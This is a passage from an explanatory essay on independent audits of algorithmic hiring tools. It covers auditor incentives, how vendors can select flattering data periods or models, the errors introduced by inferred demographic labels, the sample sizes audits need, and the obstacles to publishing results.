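An employer that followed only one of these would miss something important. The easiest gap to fix is that the criterion audit doesn't report results separately for each job, and the pymetrics audits show how much a pooled ratio can conceal.

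### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

A vendor usually pays for its own audit and can hire a different auditor next year. BABL AI states in the Gem audit that its fee is unrelated to the audit decision. That removes the incentive to pass a client for the fee, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. Lam and colleagues write that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass, and that strict independence rules can make an auditing firm lose business. They call the result "opinion shopping", a term from finance for companies looking for an auditor who will approve of them.

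Brookings suggests that the client pay before it sees the results, have no other financial relationship with the auditor, and not learn the details of the investigation. It also suggests that the auditor have the right to publish, with narrow exceptions for proprietary information that both sides agree on in advance.

Financial auditors also face professional standards, legal liability and the loss of their reputation. Brookings found in 2021 that algorithm auditors faced almost none of this. It gave the example of Ernst & Young, whose reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at Wirecard. But Ernst & Young worked under much stricter rules than any hiring auditor does, so the example also shows that strict rules don't always prevent failures. Independence makes a dishonest audit less likely, but someone still has to check the numbers.

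Experts disagree about who should run the tests in an audit. Lam and colleagues prefer the vendor to run them and the auditor to verify them, partly because auditors who run their own tests may be poor judges of that work. This arrangement is also cheaper for vendors with many models. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith and to insist on direct access to data, code or models.

The case for giving auditors direct access to the data is stronger. BABL AI checked documents and samples of data for its 2023 audit of pymetrics, but the published tables still had totals that didn't add up. A vendor could supply a file with one row per applicant, listing the job, date, group, scores, tier and outcome but no name. An auditor could then recalculate every ratio in an afternoon, and someone else could review the auditor's work.

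### How to make a tool look fair with accurate numbers

A vendor can get a flattering audit without falsifying anything, by choosing which period's data to submit. Suppose a model passes 50% of men and 39% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.78, and 500 men and 500 women apply every quarter. There is about an 83% chance that the ratio will be 0.8 or more in at least one of the year's four quarters, and the vendor could submit that quarter's data.

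The vendor can also choose which models are audited. To prevent this, the auditor should get a list of every model in use during the period and choose from it. Brookings recommends a random sample, possibly drawn separately for each type of model or job. But a small sample can miss models that treat a group badly. If five of a vendor's 50 models do, a random sample of seven has a 45% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 20 has a 7% chance. Sampling makes sense for slow work, such as reading code or reviewing questions. A computer can calculate ratios in seconds, so the auditor can check them for all 50 models.

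The auditor should write down the groups, dates, cut-offs and exclusions before seeing any results, and publish this plan with a list of any later changes. The vendor has to keep old versions of its models. Otherwise it can replace a bad model before the audit, and nobody can find out how the old model treated the applicants it rejected.

### Obstacles to publishing

**Missing demographic data.** An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and privacy law restricts how companies collect this information. Some vendors guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names. The ICO found that these vendors generally couldn't show their guesses were accurate enough, and often made them without candidates' knowledge. It concluded that using inferred data for this purpose would not comply with UK data protection law.

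When software guesses applicants' race, its mistakes usually make a gap in pass rates look smaller. Suppose 100 Black and 900 White people apply, and 35% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White applicants pass, a ratio of 0.70. The software correctly labels 60 of the Black applicants but labels the other 40 as White, and it labels 40 White applicants as Black. If its mistakes are unrelated to who passes, the measured pass rates are 41% and 49%, and the ratio rises to 0.83.

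New York's regulator prohibits inferred demographic labels in historical data, but Lam and colleagues report that it may accept them in test data. Independent researchers who have only inferred labels should check them against self-reported race and publish the error rates.

It is better to ask candidates for their demographic data than to guess it. The ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process, when candidates have less reason to fear that their answers will count against them. Reusing the equality data that companies collect from new staff would also be more accurate than guessing, but the ICO thinks it would probably break the rule against using data for a new purpose, and the data would leave out everyone the software rejected.

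**Small samples.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a pass-rate ratio of 0.8, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group if the higher-scoring group's pass rate is 50%, and about 3,200 if it is 10%. Many jobs will never have that many applicants. The auditor can combine similar jobs that use the same model, and should report how many jobs had too few applicants to test.

Publishing results for tiny groups can also reveal information about individuals. The Gem audit lists four Native American or Alaskan Native women with a scoring rate of 0.500, so two of them scored above the median. New York's rules require audits to report the size and scoring rate of such groups. Where the law allows, an auditor could publish only the group's size and give the results to the regulator alone.

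A vendor may reasonably refuse to publish its code or exact model weights to protect its trade secrets. But it can publish a table like the one for the sales job without revealing either. Brookings similarly argues that auditors need access to proprietary material but don't need to make it public. The employer should see the weights under a confidentiality agreement, since it may have to defend them in court.

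Independent researchers also need access, on terms that let others check their work. The agreement behind the 2026 pymetrics study protected the right to publish but required the university to delete the data. An independent body could instead hold the data and let a second team rerun the analysis under supervision. Lam and colleagues mention a related proposal for "auditing intermediaries", which would make sure regulators get accurate data from large online platforms.

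**Legal exposure.** An applicant who suspects discrimination usually knows only her own result, but proving discrimination often requires data on many people. A published ratio of 0.73 for her job would give her a starting point, and a company's lawyers will see that as a reason to keep the ratio private. Their concern is legitimate, because a low ratio may attract a lawsuit even though it doesn't prove discrimination, but keeping ratios private equally protects companies whose models are indefensible.

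Auditors could adopt a practice from computer security, where researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period. A vendor might get 90 days to investigate and replace a model before the auditor published both the original ratio and the new one. This would reward vendors for fixing problems, though it wouldn't protect them from claims by people the old model had already rejected. Requiring every vendor to publish the same figures would probably do more, because a vendor that reports a ratio of 0.73 now has to compete with vendors that report nothing.
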